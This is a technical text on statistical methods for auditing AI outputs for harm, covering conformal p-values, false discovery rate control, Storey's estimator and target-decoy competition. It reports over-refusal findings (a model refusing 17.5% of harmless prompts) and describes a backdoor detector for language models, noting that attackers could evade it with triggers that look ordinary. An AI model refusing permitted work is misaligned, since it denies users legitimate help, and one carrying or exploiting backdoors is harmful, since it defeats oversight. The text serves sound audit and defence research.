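With n harmless reference examples, a conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), however extreme the output. Suppose an audit has 999 references, 10,000 outputs and an FDR limit of 10%. The smallest possible p-value is 0.001. The Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff at rank k is k × 0.10/10,000, which first reaches 0.001 at k = 100, so the audit flags either at least 100 outputs or none. Deng and Fu (2026) point out in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* that, for m outputs and an FDR limit of q, the smallest possible nonzero number of flags is m/((n + 1)q), rounded up.

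The reason for this minimum is that about 10 of the 10,000 outputs would outscore all 999 references even if every output were harmless, so a list of high scorers needs at least 100 outputs to keep those 10 errors to a tenth of it. But if 1 output in 1,000 is harmful, only 10 are harmful in total. Even a judge that scored all 10 above every reference would produce a list of about 20, half of them harmless, and the procedure would flag nothing.

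Auditing more outputs doesn't help, because the minimum number of flags grows in proportion to the number of outputs. The auditor needs more references. Even with a judge that ranks perfectly, a prevalence of π requires roughly (1 − q)/(qπ) references, which is about 9,000 at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and 90,000 at 1 in 10,000. The adjusted p-values have a floor 4.6 times higher, so with them the audit in the example would need at least 460 flags instead of 100.

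Randomisation can remove the floor. Each output that outscores all 999 references gets a random p-value between 0 and 0.001 instead of exactly 0.001, and lower-ranked outputs get random values within their own steps. Deng and Fu prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR if the random draws are independent. The audit can then flag a few outputs, but which of the top scorers it flags is random. Giving the smallest draws to the highest scores breaks the guarantee. In simulations with 19 references, 1,000 candidates and a 5% target, this raised the FDR to 31% in one setting and 36% in another, compared with about 2.5% for independent draws. Randomisation also adds no information about how harmless outputs score, so it generally can't replace a larger reference set.

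### A test on email

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, tested conformal thresholds with language models as judges. The task was to catch phishing and spam emails, so the results don't cover harmful AI outputs. They trained BERT, a small model, for the task, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for a probability of phishing. The three models scored 39,935 public emails. The reference set contained 2,000 legitimate emails, and the test set contained 3,911 legitimate and 4,080 unwanted ones. They aimed for a false positive rate of 1% and compared the conformal threshold with one tuned on a separate labelled set.

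| Judge | Threshold | False positive rate | Recall | Share of flags wrong at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Tuned | 0.8% | 99.6% | 29% |
| BERT | Conformal | 0.6% | 99.5% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Tuned | 4.0% | 93.8% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Conformal | 0.8% | 87.5% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | Tuned | 1.5% | 88.7% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | Conformal | 0.1% | 56.4% | about 8% |

The last column shows the reported figures for BERT and, for the other two models, precision calculated from their error rates.

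All three conformal thresholds met the 1% target, but two of the three tuned thresholds missed it. At 2% prevalence, up to 31% of the conformal thresholds' flags would still be wrong, because the target applied only to the false positive rate. To limit the share of wrong flags, an auditor would have to apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the p-values, which Bista and colleagues did not do.

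GPT-4o's recall fell steeply because it used only 10 distinct scores. Claude used only 11. With so few values, a threshold could move only in large steps, and the last step, to a false positive rate below 1%, removed a third of GPT-4o's detections. Asking GPT-4o three times at a nonzero temperature, a setting that makes its answers vary, and averaging the scores produced 105 distinct values and raised recall to 73% at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Random tie-breaking raised recall to 80%, but 17% of decisions then depended on the random draw. An auditor who asks a language model for a harm score from 1 to 10 would have the same problem of too few distinct scores.

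BERT's false positive rate averaged 0.6% with either 100 or 1,000 reference examples, but the standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points with 100 and 0.2 with 1,000. Bista and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000.

### When deployment traffic differs from the references

A conformal p-value tests whether an output could have come from the same source as the references, which is not quite the same as testing whether it is harmless. If the references are a year old and users have since started asking for crime fiction, harmless crime fiction can get very small p-values because it isn't exchangeable with the references, even though it is a true null.

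Bista and colleagues simulated such a change by taking the references from one collection of legitimate email and the test messages from another. With references from Enron's archive, BERT wrongly flagged 2.1% of legitimate messages from the SpamAssassin collection, about twice the target. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1.7% when they swapped the two collections. Claude stayed below 1% in both directions, so the effect depends on the judge as well as the traffic. If 10% of an audit's flags are wrong, a false positive rate 2.1 times as high would raise that share to about 19%, assuming the same number of correct flags.

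The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If this distance is ε between the harmless traffic and the references, the false positive rate at a cutoff of α is at most α + ε. This general bound is too loose to help much with rare harms. At a cutoff of 0.001, a shift of one percentage point would allow a false positive rate of 1.1%, eleven times the intended rate.

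In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed weighting the references so that their mix matches the new traffic. If crime fiction is 1% of the references but 10% of current outputs, each crime fiction reference would count for more. The auditor has to know or estimate the weights, and weighting can't help if the references contain no crime fiction. Bista and colleagues mention this remedy but don't test it.

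References can also be unrepresentative from the start. Teams often collect them from outputs that an earlier filter cleared, which leaves out harmless outputs that look harmful. A new harmless output that looks harmful then outscores nearly every reference. A safer source is a random sample of all traffic, including outputs the filter rejected, that people have labelled.

### When some references are harmful

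A large random sample will contain some harmful outputs that nobody noticed. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that these usually make the test too strict. A competent judge gives harmful references high scores, which raises the p-values of new outputs. Suppose 20 of 1,000 references are harmful and outscore the other 980. A new harmful output that outscores half of those 20 gets a p-value of 11/1,001, or about 0.011. With only the 980 harmless references, its p-value would be 1/981, or about 0.001. The audit therefore makes fewer false flags than it allows for, but it also misses more harm.

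With n₀ harmless and n₁ harmful references, the chance that a harmless output has a p-value of α or less is at most

α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F₁),

where F₁ is the expected share of harmful references whose scores are at or below the cutoff score. If the judge ranks harm highly, F₁ is small and the bound falls below α. If the judge is blind to some kind of harm and scores it lower than harmless text, F₁ can be close to 1 and the bound exceeds α. Even then the damage is small. Setting F₁ to 1 gives α × (1 + n₁/(n₀ + 1)), so with 5% of the references harmful, a nominal 1% could become at most about 1.05%.

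Trying to clean the reference set can do far more damage. Deleting the references with the highest scores removes those most likely to be harmful, but it also removes harmless ones that happen to look harmful. Say an auditor deletes the top 50 of 1,000 references, and 20 of those 50 were harmless. About 2% of new harmless outputs will then outscore every remaining reference and get a p-value of 1/951, or about 0.1%. That p-value understates a harmless output's chance of scoring that high by a factor of about 20.

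Bashari and colleagues measured this on six image datasets, using ordinary photographs as the harmless examples and images from other collections as the outliers. The target false positive rate was 1%.

| Treatment of the reference set | False positive rate with 1% outliers | With 3% | With 5% | Power with 5%, relative to no cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.0 |
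| Delete the highest scores | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.2 |
| Label the 50 highest, delete only outliers | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| Label 50 at random, use only those found clean | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Perfect cleaning (for comparison) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 2.0 |

Deleting the highest-scoring reference examples broke the guarantee, even though the number deleted matched the number of outliers. Labelling the 50 highest-scoring examples and deleting only the real outliers among them recovered most of the lost power. Using the same 50 labels to build a small clean reference set was useless, because 50 reference examples can't give a p-value below 1/51, or about 2%.

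The proof for the labelling method covers at most α(n + 1) labels, where α is the cutoff and n is the number of references. Covering 50 labels would take about 5,000 references at a cutoff of 1%, and about 50,000 at 0.1%. The method also worked with more labels in experiments, but the experiments only tested false positive rates of 1% and above, and an audit for rare harms would use much lower cutoffs.

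### Storey's estimator

Some audits can calculate p-values without any references, as when an auditor tests a pattern in a model's errors by shuffling. The p-values of true nulls are then uniform, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this is enough to estimate how many true nulls there are. The usual starting point is the two-group mixture model,

f(p) = π₀·f₀(p) + (1 − π₀)·f₁(p),

where π₀ is the share of candidates that are true nulls, f₀ is the distribution of their p-values, f₁ is the distribution for candidates that have the property, and f is the distribution of all the p-values together. The auditor sees only f.

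John Storey's estimator, from 2002, relies on the large p-values. Candidates with the property tend to have small ones, so nearly everything above some value λ should be a true null. True nulls are evenly spread, so a share 1 − λ of them should fall there:

estimated π₀ = (number of p-values above λ) / (m(1 − λ)).

An audit of 1,000 candidates might produce 420 p-values above 0.5 and 60 below 0.01. If the 420 are true nulls, about another 420 true nulls should fall below 0.5, for a total of 840, or 84% of the candidates. About 1% of the 840, or 8.4, should have p-values below 0.01, so the estimated share of false flags among the 60 is 8.4/60, or 14%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure in effect treats all 1,000 candidates as true nulls, which would give 10/60, or 17%.

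The 14% is an expected value. If the candidates are independent, the actual number of false flags would usually be between 3 and 15, or 5% to 25% of the 60. With a higher λ, the count includes fewer candidates that have the property, but the estimate is noisier because it uses fewer p-values.

Storey's estimator also works with conformal p-values, and Bates and colleagues proved that combining it with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR on average over reference sets. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *High-Power Training Data Identification with Provable Statistical Guarantees*, used a closely related estimator to find texts that a language model had been trained on. Their references were texts that the model can't have seen, such as articles written after its training ended. For GPT-NeoX-20B, allowing for the estimated share of true nulls (π₀) raised power from 5%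 to 12% at an FDR target of 10%, and from 44% to 75% at a target of 50%. Power rose because many of the candidates were training texts. In an audit for rare harms, π₀ is close to 1, so the same adjustment would barely raise power.

The 14% also assumes that the auditor chose the cutoff of 0.01 in advance. Auditors often want a certain number of leads and relax the FDR limit until they get them. In *Discovery-Targeted False Discovery Rate Control*, Gao (2026) gives an example in which an investigator wants about 50 of 3,170 genes for further study. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flags none at a limit of 5% and reaches 50 at about 22%. Reporting 22% as if it had been chosen in advance may not control the FDR, because the same data determined both the limit and the flags. Gao instead mixes in artificial p-values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, chooses the limit from the mixture without knowing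 which are artificial, and only then uses the artificial ones as references. This method flagged 64 genes at a reported limit of 24%.

### Local false discovery rates

An average over 60 flags hides large differences between them. The local false discovery rate is the probability that a candidate with a particular p-value or score is a true null:

local FDR = π₀·f₀(p) / f(p).

Suppose 40 of the 60 p-values are below 0.002 and 5 are between 0.008 and 0.010. Each of these intervals should contain about 840 × 0.002 = 1.7 true nulls, so about 4% of the first group would be false, compared with 34% of the second. An auditor with time to review only a few flags could start with the second group to remove errors, or accept the first group without review.

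*SAFER* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker has planted to make a model misbehave. The method uses the scores of known clean inputs, the scores of the unlabelled inputs and Storey's estimator with λ = 0.9 to estimate how likely each input is to be clean. It then accepts as many inputs as it can while keeping the estimated share of backdoored ones among them below a limit.

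Reversing the roles in this way makes it unsafe to overestimate π₀. When an audit flags harm, harmful candidates with large p-values inflate the estimate of π₀, so the audit overstates its error rate. The same inflation in a filter that accepts clean inputs makes every input look cleaner than it is, so the filter accepts too many bad ones. Hu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that no backdoored input ever has a p-value above λ. An attacker who can make a trigger look ordinary to the detector would violate that assumption.

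### Why unlabelled scores can't settle the harmless share

The estimate of 840 true nulls assumed that no harmful candidate had a p-value above 0.5, which the data can't confirm. The same 1,000 p-values could come from 600 true nulls and 400 harmful candidates if the judge scores 240 of the harmful ones as it scores harmless ones. The p-values of those 240 would then be evenly spread, like those of the true nulls.

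*Estimation of Proportion of Null Hypotheses Under Dependence* (2024) gives the general argument. For any γ between 0 and π₀, an auditor can rewrite the mixture as

f = γ·f₀ + (1 − γ)·g, with g = [(π₀ − γ)·f₀ + (1 − π₀)·f₁] / (1 − γ).

The new g is a valid distribution for the harmful group, which now includes some of the harmless-looking candidates. If π₀ = 0.84 fits the data, so does every smaller value, including zero.

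This freedom disappears if some region of scores contains only harmless candidates. In that region g must be zero, but any γ below π₀ leaves a share of f₀ in g and makes it positive, so γ must equal π₀. *On efficient estimators of the proportion of true null hypotheses* (2012) calls a condition of this kind purity, and notes that it is sufficient but not necessary. Assumptions about the shapes of the distributions, such as that both groups are normal, can also remove the freedom.

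The gap is sometimes negligible. *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing* (2012) considers a two-sided test of whether an average is zero. With m observations and a true effect of θ standard deviations, the density of p-values near 1 is e^(−mθ²/2) times what it would be without an effect. For 40 observations and an effect of half a standard deviation, that factor is 0.7%, so hardly any real effects would be mistaken for true nulls. An audit that tests a behaviour pattern on many prompts may come close to this. A single judge score for a single output is only one observation, so the gap may not be negligible.

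Extra information about each candidate, such as its topic, is of limited help. If harm is more common in some topics but harmful outputs score alike in all of them, comparing topics gives the ratio of their prevalences but not the prevalences themselves. *Two-component Mixture Model in the Presence of Covariates* (2018) shows that many reasonable models of how prevalence varies do determine the prevalences, but the estimates then depend on the model's formula being right.

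As long as the p-values are valid, Storey's estimator gives the largest harmless share that fits the data, apart from sampling error, so the 14% is an upper estimate of the FDR. With 600 true nulls instead of 840, only 6 of the 60 flags would be false, or 10%. The auditor can't learn how much harm the judge fails to detect.

### Efron's empirical null

Raw scores from a judge are not p-values, and without references the auditor doesn't know f₀ either. Bradley Efron's empirical null estimates f₀ from the candidates themselves. It applies to z-scores. If the test's assumptions hold, the z-scores of true nulls follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Efron noticed that in large studies the bulk of the z-scores is often wider or narrower than this distribution, or off-centre. He therefore fitted a normal distribution to the central bulk, estimating its mean and standard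 deviation from the data. This method assumes that most z-scores near zero belong to true nulls.

The estimated false discovery rate can depend heavily on the choice of null distribution. Suppose 200 of 10,000 candidates have z-scores above 3. Under the theoretical null, N(0, 1), about 13 true nulls should score that high, so roughly 7% of the 200 flags would be false. If the null is instead fitted to the central bulk of the scores, and that bulk has a standard deviation of 1.3, the expected number is about 105, and more than half of the flags would be false.

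The method needs harm to be rare, which is usually true in audits. *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution* (2019) assumes that most candidates are true nulls with a common normal distribution and makes no assumptions about the rest. It describes this as a minimal condition for identifying the null. *A nonparametric empirical Bayes framework for large-scale multiple testing* (2011) instead identifies the null by assuming that candidates with the property have heavier-tailed scores, so extreme scores are more likely to be real findings.

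Both assumptions are doubtful for an AI judge. Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs score above 90 out of 100, and all the others score below 60. The 200 may be harmful, or they may be harmless crime fiction that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. The scores are the same either way, but the share of false flags is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second. An empirical null fitted to the 9,800 low scores would treat the 200 as real findings in both cases, because the method assumes that harmless outputs don't form a separate high-scoring cluster. To tell the cases apart, the auditor needs labels, harmless references that include crime fiction, or decoys in addition to the scores.

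## Decoy candidates and the equal-chance assumption

An auditor who wants to know whether a judge is overreacting to a harmless crime story should compare the story's score with the scores of other harmless crime stories rather than recipes. The decoy method pairs each candidate with its own artificial counterpart, called a decoy. The judge scores both, and the auditor estimates the number of false flags from the number of decoys that outscore their candidates.

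### Matching spectra to peptides

The method comes from proteomics. To learn which proteins a sample contains, researchers cut them into peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. A mass spectrometer breaks up each peptide and records the masses of the fragments as a spectrum. Software compares the spectrum with predictions for the peptides in a database and keeps the best match. Every spectrum has a best match, even if its peptide is missing from the database, so some matches are wrong. Researchers have no labels showing which ones.

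Researchers therefore add a second database of decoys, which they make by reversing or shuffling the real sequences, called targets. The sample shouldn't contain any decoy sequences, so a match to one is an error. If the two databases are equal in size and similar in composition, a spectrum that is matched wrongly should match a decoy as often as a target. So if 9 high-scoring spectra match decoys, about 9 others have probably matched the wrong target.

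Elias and Gygi described this method in detail in 2007. Etourneau and Burger (2022) recount in *Challenging targets or describing mismatches* that no statistical theory supported the idea when it first appeared. In 2015, proofs came from He, Fu and colleagues, in *A theoretical foundation of the target-decoy search strategy*, and from Barber and Candès, whose "knockoffs" are decoys for the variables in a regression.

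### Competition and separate scoring

Target-decoy competition compares each target's score with its decoy's and keeps only the higher one, called the pair's winning score. A label records whether the target or the decoy won. The audit can flag only targets that beat their decoys.

An auditor can also skip the competition and count all the decoys that score above the threshold, as Repantis and colleagues did in their audit of language models' mistakes. This count overestimates the number of false discoveries if many candidates have the property, because it includes those candidates' decoys. Suppose 400 of 1,000 candidates are harmful, and 5% of harmless texts score above the threshold. About 50 of the 1,000 decoys will then score above it, but only about 30 of the 600 harmless candidates will. The auditor would have to multiply the count by the share of true nulls (60% here), which is hard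 to estimate.

Competition avoids this problem. If the 400 harmful candidates all beat their decoys, those decoys aren't counted, which leaves about 29 decoy wins and 29 false target wins above the threshold. But a harmful candidate that loses to its decoy can't be flagged, however high its score.

### The estimate and the added 1

If D is the number of decoy wins at or above a threshold and T the number of target wins, the estimate is

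estimated FDR = (D + 1) / T.

With 9 decoy wins and 200 target wins, the estimated FDR is (9 + 1)/200, or 5%. To control the FDR at a limit α, the auditor finds the lowest threshold at which the estimate is at most α and flags every target win at or above that threshold.

Because the numerator is always at least 1, the audit has to flag either no candidates or at least 1/α candidates, which is 10 at a limit of 10% and 100 at a limit of 1%. A study with 80 tests therefore can't make any discoveries at 1%, however strong the evidence, as He, Li and colleagues (2018) point out in *Null-free False Discovery Rate Control Using Decoy Permutations for Multiple Testing*.

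The 1 is necessary because the auditor chooses the threshold after seeing the results. He, Fu and colleagues proved that D/T doesn't underestimate the FDR on average when the threshold is fixed in advance. But suppose every candidate is a true null and the auditor looks for a threshold where D/T is at most 1%. Half the time, the highest-scoring pair is a target win. The estimate at that score is 0/1, so the audit flags at least one candidate, and all its flags are wrong. The FDR is therefore at least 50%. In tests on real spectra with a 5% limit, the FDR without the 1 was as high as 50% when there were few correct matches. With many correct matches, the two formulas gave almost the same result.

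A smaller constant would allow shorter lists, but *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Competition* (Rajchert and Keich, 2022) shows that it can't help at limits of 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%. At 10%, any constant above 0.9 produces the same flags as 1, because wins are whole numbers. A constant of 0.9 would allow a list of 9 flags with no decoy wins, but it breaks the guarantee. The paper's counterexample is a long ranking that repeats a block of eight real findings followed by three true nulls. In simulations of this kind with a 5% limit and a constant of 0.95, the FDR appeared to exceed the limit with only about 300 candidates.

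### The two assumptions

The guarantee requires two assumptions about the true nulls. Luo, Ebadi and colleagues (2022) state them together in *Competition-based control of the false discovery proportion*. Given all the winning scores and the labels of all candidates that have the property:

- Equal chance: each true null is a target win with probability 1/2 and a decoy win with probability 1/2.
- Independence: the labels of the true nulls are independent of one another.

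With L for a label, which is 1 for a target win, and W for the winning scores, both assumptions fit in one line:

P(Lᵢ = 1 | W₁, …, Wₘ and all other labels) = 1/2 for every true null i.

A harmless target and its decoy must have an equal chance of winning at every winning score, not just overall. Suppose decoys win 500 of 1,000 harmless pairs, but only 18 of the 90 with the highest scores. At a threshold that includes those 90 pairs, targets have 72 false wins, so the estimate based on decoy wins is about a quarter of what it should be. Checking only the overall win rate would not reveal this error.

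The assumptions don't restrict candidates that have the property. If a decoy beats one of them, D rises and the estimate becomes more conservative. The assumptions also don't require harmless candidates to score alike, so one harmless candidate and its decoy can score around 10 and another pair around 90.

In proteomics, the way researchers construct decoys can violate the equal-chance assumption. In *Comparison of false-discovery rates of various decoy databases*, Lee, Park and Kim (2021) attribute both overestimates and underestimates of the false discovery rate to differences between the numbers of distinct target and decoy peptides. For example, if a database lists the same peptide twice, shuffling each copy separately can turn one distinct target into two distinct decoys. Wrong matches will then fall on decoys too often, and the estimate will be too high. Etourneau and Burger add that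 some data filters can also violate the assumption, and that little is known about how often it holds.

Independence fails when several candidates are nearly the same. He, Fu and colleagues consider more than 20 spectra from one peptide, all wrongly matched to the same sequence. Half the time, that sequence is a target, which gives more than 20 target wins and no decoy wins. The estimate is then below 5%, even with the added 1, although every match is wrong. The FDR is therefore at least 50%. In data from worms, where an average of 1.84 spectra shared each wrong peptide, the FDR for spectra was significantly above the 5% limit. In human data the average was 1.05, and the FDR was close to the limit. The remedy is to keep only the best-scoring spectrum for each peptide.

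### Why fair coin flips are enough

Let V be the number of false target wins at or above the chosen threshold. The false discovery proportion is

V/T = V/(D + 1) × (D + 1)/T ≤ α × V/(D + 1),

because the auditor chose a threshold where (D + 1)/T is at most α. It remains to show that V/(D + 1) averages no more than 1. Decoy wins against candidates that have the property only increase D, so the proof can ignore them and count only the decoy wins among true nulls, D₀.

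We start with a threshold low enough to include all n true nulls. Their labels are n fair coin flips, with heads for a target win and tails for a decoy win. The D₀ tails divide the V heads into D₀ + 1 groups, some possibly empty, and all the groups have the same average size. The average of V/(D₀ + 1) is therefore the average size of the first group, which is the run of heads before the first tail. This run has at least one head with probability 1/2, at least two with probability 1/4, and so on, so its average length is 1/2 + 1/4 + … + (1/2)ⁿ = 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, which is less than 1. The calculation uses the equal-chance assumption for the 1/2 and independence to multiply the probabilities.

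As the threshold rises, the true nulls are removed one at a time, starting with the lowest score. If three target wins and one decoy win remain, V/(D₀ + 1) is 3/2. The next null removed is a target win with probability 3/4, which changes the ratio to 2/2, or a decoy win with probability 1/4, which changes it to 3/1. The average is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.5, the same as before. The average stays the same for any number of target and decoy wins, except that the ratio falls once no decoy wins are left. This result requires the chance that a decoy wins to be the same at every score. If decoys won less often at high scores, the nulls removed first would include too many decoy wins, and the ratio would tend to rise.

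The auditor raises the threshold from the bottom and stops at the first value where the estimate is at most α, so the stopping point of this process depends on the data. The decision to stop depends on how many wins of each kind remain, not on their order, so the auditor can't use the order of later wins to pick a favorable stopping point. The average of V/(D₀ + 1) at the stopping point is therefore still below 1, and the FDR is below α.

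### Unequal chances and several decoys

The chances can be unequal if the auditor knows their ratio. If a true null is r times as likely to be a decoy win as a target win, the estimate becomes (D + 1)/(rT), and He, Fu and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds. With r = 3, an audit at a limit of 1% needs at least 34 flags instead of 100. But if the auditor assumes r = 1 when decoys win only half as often as true nulls, the true FDR could be about 10% when the reported FDR is 5%.

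Giving each candidate several decoys makes r larger. In the simplest version, from *Multiple competition-based FDR control for peptide detection* (Emery, Hasam and colleagues, 2019), a candidate wins only if it beats all d of its decoys. A true null does so with probability 1/(d + 1), so r = d. With nine decoys per candidate, the minimum at a 1% limit falls to 12 flags. But the judge has to score ten texts per candidate instead of two, and a harmful output has to beat nine decoys instead of one. Other versions also count a candidate as a winner if it ranks near the top of its group. On real data, the multiple-decoy methods found up to 50% more peptides at low FDR limits than single-decoy methods.

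He, Li and colleagues add a middle category that the procedure ignores. A candidate is a target win if it ranks in the top 1/(2r) of its group, a decoy win if it ranks in the bottom half, and otherwise falls in the middle. With r = 10, their study of 80 tests could report as few as 10 discoveries at a 1% limit. If r is too large, many real findings will fall in the middle category. The researchers suggest choosing r on a separate part of the data.

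With so few decoys per candidate, calculating an ordinary p-value for each candidate from its own decoys would work badly. With nine decoys, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10, so at a 10% limit the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure could flag only all the candidates or none. Pooling all the decoys would allow much smaller p-values, but they would be valid only if harmless candidates of every kind score alike. Lee, Barber and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compound p-values for competition-based testing* how competition avoids both problems. It first compares each candidate with its own decoys, then compares the winning candidates with the winning decoys across all candidates. They prove that this is the same as applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to "compound" p-values, which are valid on average over all candidates but not necessarily for each one.

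They also cover audits in which some candidates have more decoys than others. A decoy win counts as 1/n, where n is the number of decoys in that group. The FDR may exceed the limit by a factor of at most two if only one group differs in size, but the factor has no fixed bound in general. In their simulations and real data, the FDR usually stayed within the limit. An auditor who wants an exact guarantee can randomly discard decoys until every group is the same size. Candidates can also share decoys, but the proofs then require a constant much larger than 1.

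### Bounds on a single audit's errors

All these guarantees apply to the average over repeated audits. Luo and colleagues ran competition 900 times on data from a known mixture of proteins, with a 5% limit on the false discovery rate. The false discovery proportion averaged 4.7%, but in some runs it was far above 5%.

They therefore propose a procedure that limits the chance of a bad list, for example to a 5% chance that more than 10% of flags are wrong. It goes down the ranking from the highest winning score and checks at each point whether there are few enough decoy wins. If the top i pairs include d decoy wins, more than a share α of the target wins would be wrong if at least k of them were wrong, where k is (i − d)α rounded down, plus 1. There would then be at least k + d true nulls, of which only d were decoy wins. The check passes if the probability of getting d or fewer tails in k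 + d fair coin flips is at most γ, the accepted chance of a bad list. The procedure stops at the first failure and flags the target wins above it, or nothing if the first check fails.

Suppose the limit is 10% and γ is 5%. With 40 target wins and no decoy wins, at least five target wins would have to be false to exceed the limit. The probability of five heads in a row is 1/32, or about 3%, which is below γ. With 39 target wins, four false ones would be enough, and the probability of four heads in a row is 1/16, or about 6%, which is above γ. The audit therefore needs at least 40 flags, compared with 10 for control of the average. The earlier example of 9 decoy wins and 200 target wins had an estimated FDR of 5%. It passes the check with a limit of 9% but fails with a limit of 8%. Exceeding 9% would take 19 false flags, and the probability of 9 or fewer tails in 28 coin flips is 4.4%.

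An auditor who prefers the longer list can keep it and use the algorithms in *Bounding the FDP in competition-based control of the FDR* (2023) to calculate an upper bound on its false discovery proportion.

### Conformal tests and competition as one procedure

Conformal tests compare candidates with references, and competition compares them with decoys. Deng and Fu (2026), in *The Randomized BH*, prove that both are cases of one procedure. Each finds the lowest threshold at which

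factor × (1 + comparison scores at or above the threshold) / (flags at or above the threshold) ≤ α.

| | Conformal test | Competition with one decoy each |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison scores | Harmless references | Winning scores of decoys |
| Factor | m/(n + 1), for m candidates and n references | 1 |
| What separates tested items from comparisons | The auditor's choice of references | A coin flip within each harmless pair |

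The formula also implies a minimum number of flags for both methods. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs and 999 references, the factor is 10, so the minimum is 100 flags at a 10% limit. In competition the factor is 1, so the minimum is 10. An auditor with 9,999 references would also have a factor of 1, so the lower minimum comes from having as many decoys as candidates.

To connect the two methods, Deng and Fu show that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does not need a valid p-value for every true null. It is enough that a true null picked at random has a valid p-value, and that a larger value for it never makes larger values for the other candidates less likely. Conformal p-values meet this condition when the references and harmless candidates are exchangeable. In competition, the coin flips divide the true nulls at random into those that beat their decoys and those that lost. The scores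 of the winning decoys then serve as references for the true nulls that won. Some of these decoys may have beaten candidates that have the property, but their scores only raise the p-values.

This random division makes competition less sensitive than a conformal test to differences among harmless candidates. Crime fiction can score far higher than recipes without causing a problem, as long as each story is equally likely to beat its decoy or lose to it.

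Etourneau and Burger nevertheless prefer methods that estimate the distribution of scores among incorrect matches, at least in proteomics. They found competition considerably less stable, which they suspect is because decoys are generated randomly. If an audit averages 9 decoy wins, a single run could easily give anywhere from 4 to 15 by chance. With 200 target wins, the estimate would then range from 2.5% to 8%. Repeating the competition with new decoys and averaging the counts makes the estimate steadier but takes more computation.

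### The method for an output audit

For an audit of single outputs with one decoy each, the steps are:

1. For each output, write or find a decoy that is harmless under the audit's definition but otherwise matches it in topic, length and style.
2. Score the output and the decoy with the same judge and the same prompt, without revealing which is which.
3. Keep the higher score and record whether the output or the decoy won. Break ties at random.
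4. Find the lowest threshold at which (D + 1)/T is at most the chosen limit.
5. Flag every output that beat its decoy with a score at or above that threshold.

The judge doesn't have to be accurate. It can give high scores to harmless crime stories as long as it gives equally high scores to their decoys. As with conformal p-values, a poor judge reduces power, but the limit on false flags still holds.

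Equal chance means that when an output is harmless, the higher score in the pair is equally likely to belong to the output or the decoy, however high that score is. Decoys blander than real text would violate this assumption. If decoys won only one in five of the high-scoring harmless pairs, 9 decoy wins would imply about 36 false flags. That is 18% of 200 flags, but the estimated false discovery rate would still be 5%. Experiments are needed to determine whether generated text can match real outputs closely enough.

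The auditor can also break the equal-chance assumption by accident. Discarding decoys that the judge scores as harmful removes the ones most likely to win, so the estimated false discovery rate becomes too low. Decoys that really are harmful win too often, which makes the estimate too high. If the judge uses only a few distinct scores, giving every tie to the real output would create extra false flags without the decoy wins needed to estimate their number.

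Independence means that knowing which side won in one harmless pair doesn't help predict the winner of another. Twenty-five copies of the same harmless answer, all paired with the same decoy, would win or lose together. As with peptides, the auditor can group near-duplicates and keep only the highest-scoring pair from each group. A phrase that the judge misreads in thousands of outputs doesn't necessarily break this assumption. If the decoys contain the phrase too, the scores in each pair rise together and either side can still win. If the decoys leave it out, the harmless outputs that contain it will nearly all win. The audit will then flag those outputs, but their pairs will add almost no decoy wins to the estimate of false discoveries.

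## Whether generated harmless examples can replace unknown real ones

A language model can write thousands of harmless texts in an afternoon, so generated text is the cheapest source of decoys and reference examples. These synthetic negatives can stand in for the harmless outputs that nobody has labelled if three premises hold:

1. They are harmless under the audit's definition.
2. The judge scores them, on the whole, as it scores real harmless outputs.
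3. The scores also match above the audit's threshold, where the flags are.

In some statistical problems, the premises hold by construction. For example, Gao's artificial p-values follow the known distribution for true nulls, and the guarantee still holds if the real null p-values tend to be larger. No formula gives the distribution of a judge's scores on harmless text such as crime fiction, so each premise needs evidence when the examples are generated text.

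### Why a false harm flag is hard to imitate

Decoys work well in proteomics because wrong peptide matches are close to random. This is why He and colleagues could assume that a shuffled sequence is as likely as a real one to fit a spectrum by chance.

A judge's false flags usually fall on harmless texts that contain harmful subject matter, such as a novel that describes a murder, a medical leaflet that lists dangerous doses, a moderator's report that quotes abuse, or a security course that explains how an attack works. Shuffling the words of such a text would produce gibberish, and the auditor couldn't infer from the judge's score on gibberish how it scores the original.

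Refusals of harmless requests, a related kind of false alarm, also tend to have systematic causes. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) sampled four answers from a model with 8 billion parameters to each of many harmless prompts that look like attempts to bypass its safeguards. The model refused 17.5% of the time. It refused about 9% of the prompts all four times, whereas it would have done so for only about 1 prompt in 1,000 if each refusal were independent.

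A useful decoy therefore has to contain whatever confuses the judge, without the harm. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) comes close to describing how to make such decoys. Its generated training set, FakeHarm, covers 18 types of harmless prompt that look dangerous, including words with two meanings, figurative language, professional contexts, historical discussion and satire. But the generator writes five prompts for each cell of a grid, so the mix reflects the grid and not how often each type occurs in real use. If crime fiction causes half of a judge's false flags but makes up only a twentieth of the decoys, the number of flagged decoys will probably be too low, and a type of confusion that nobody thought to include will add nothing to that number.

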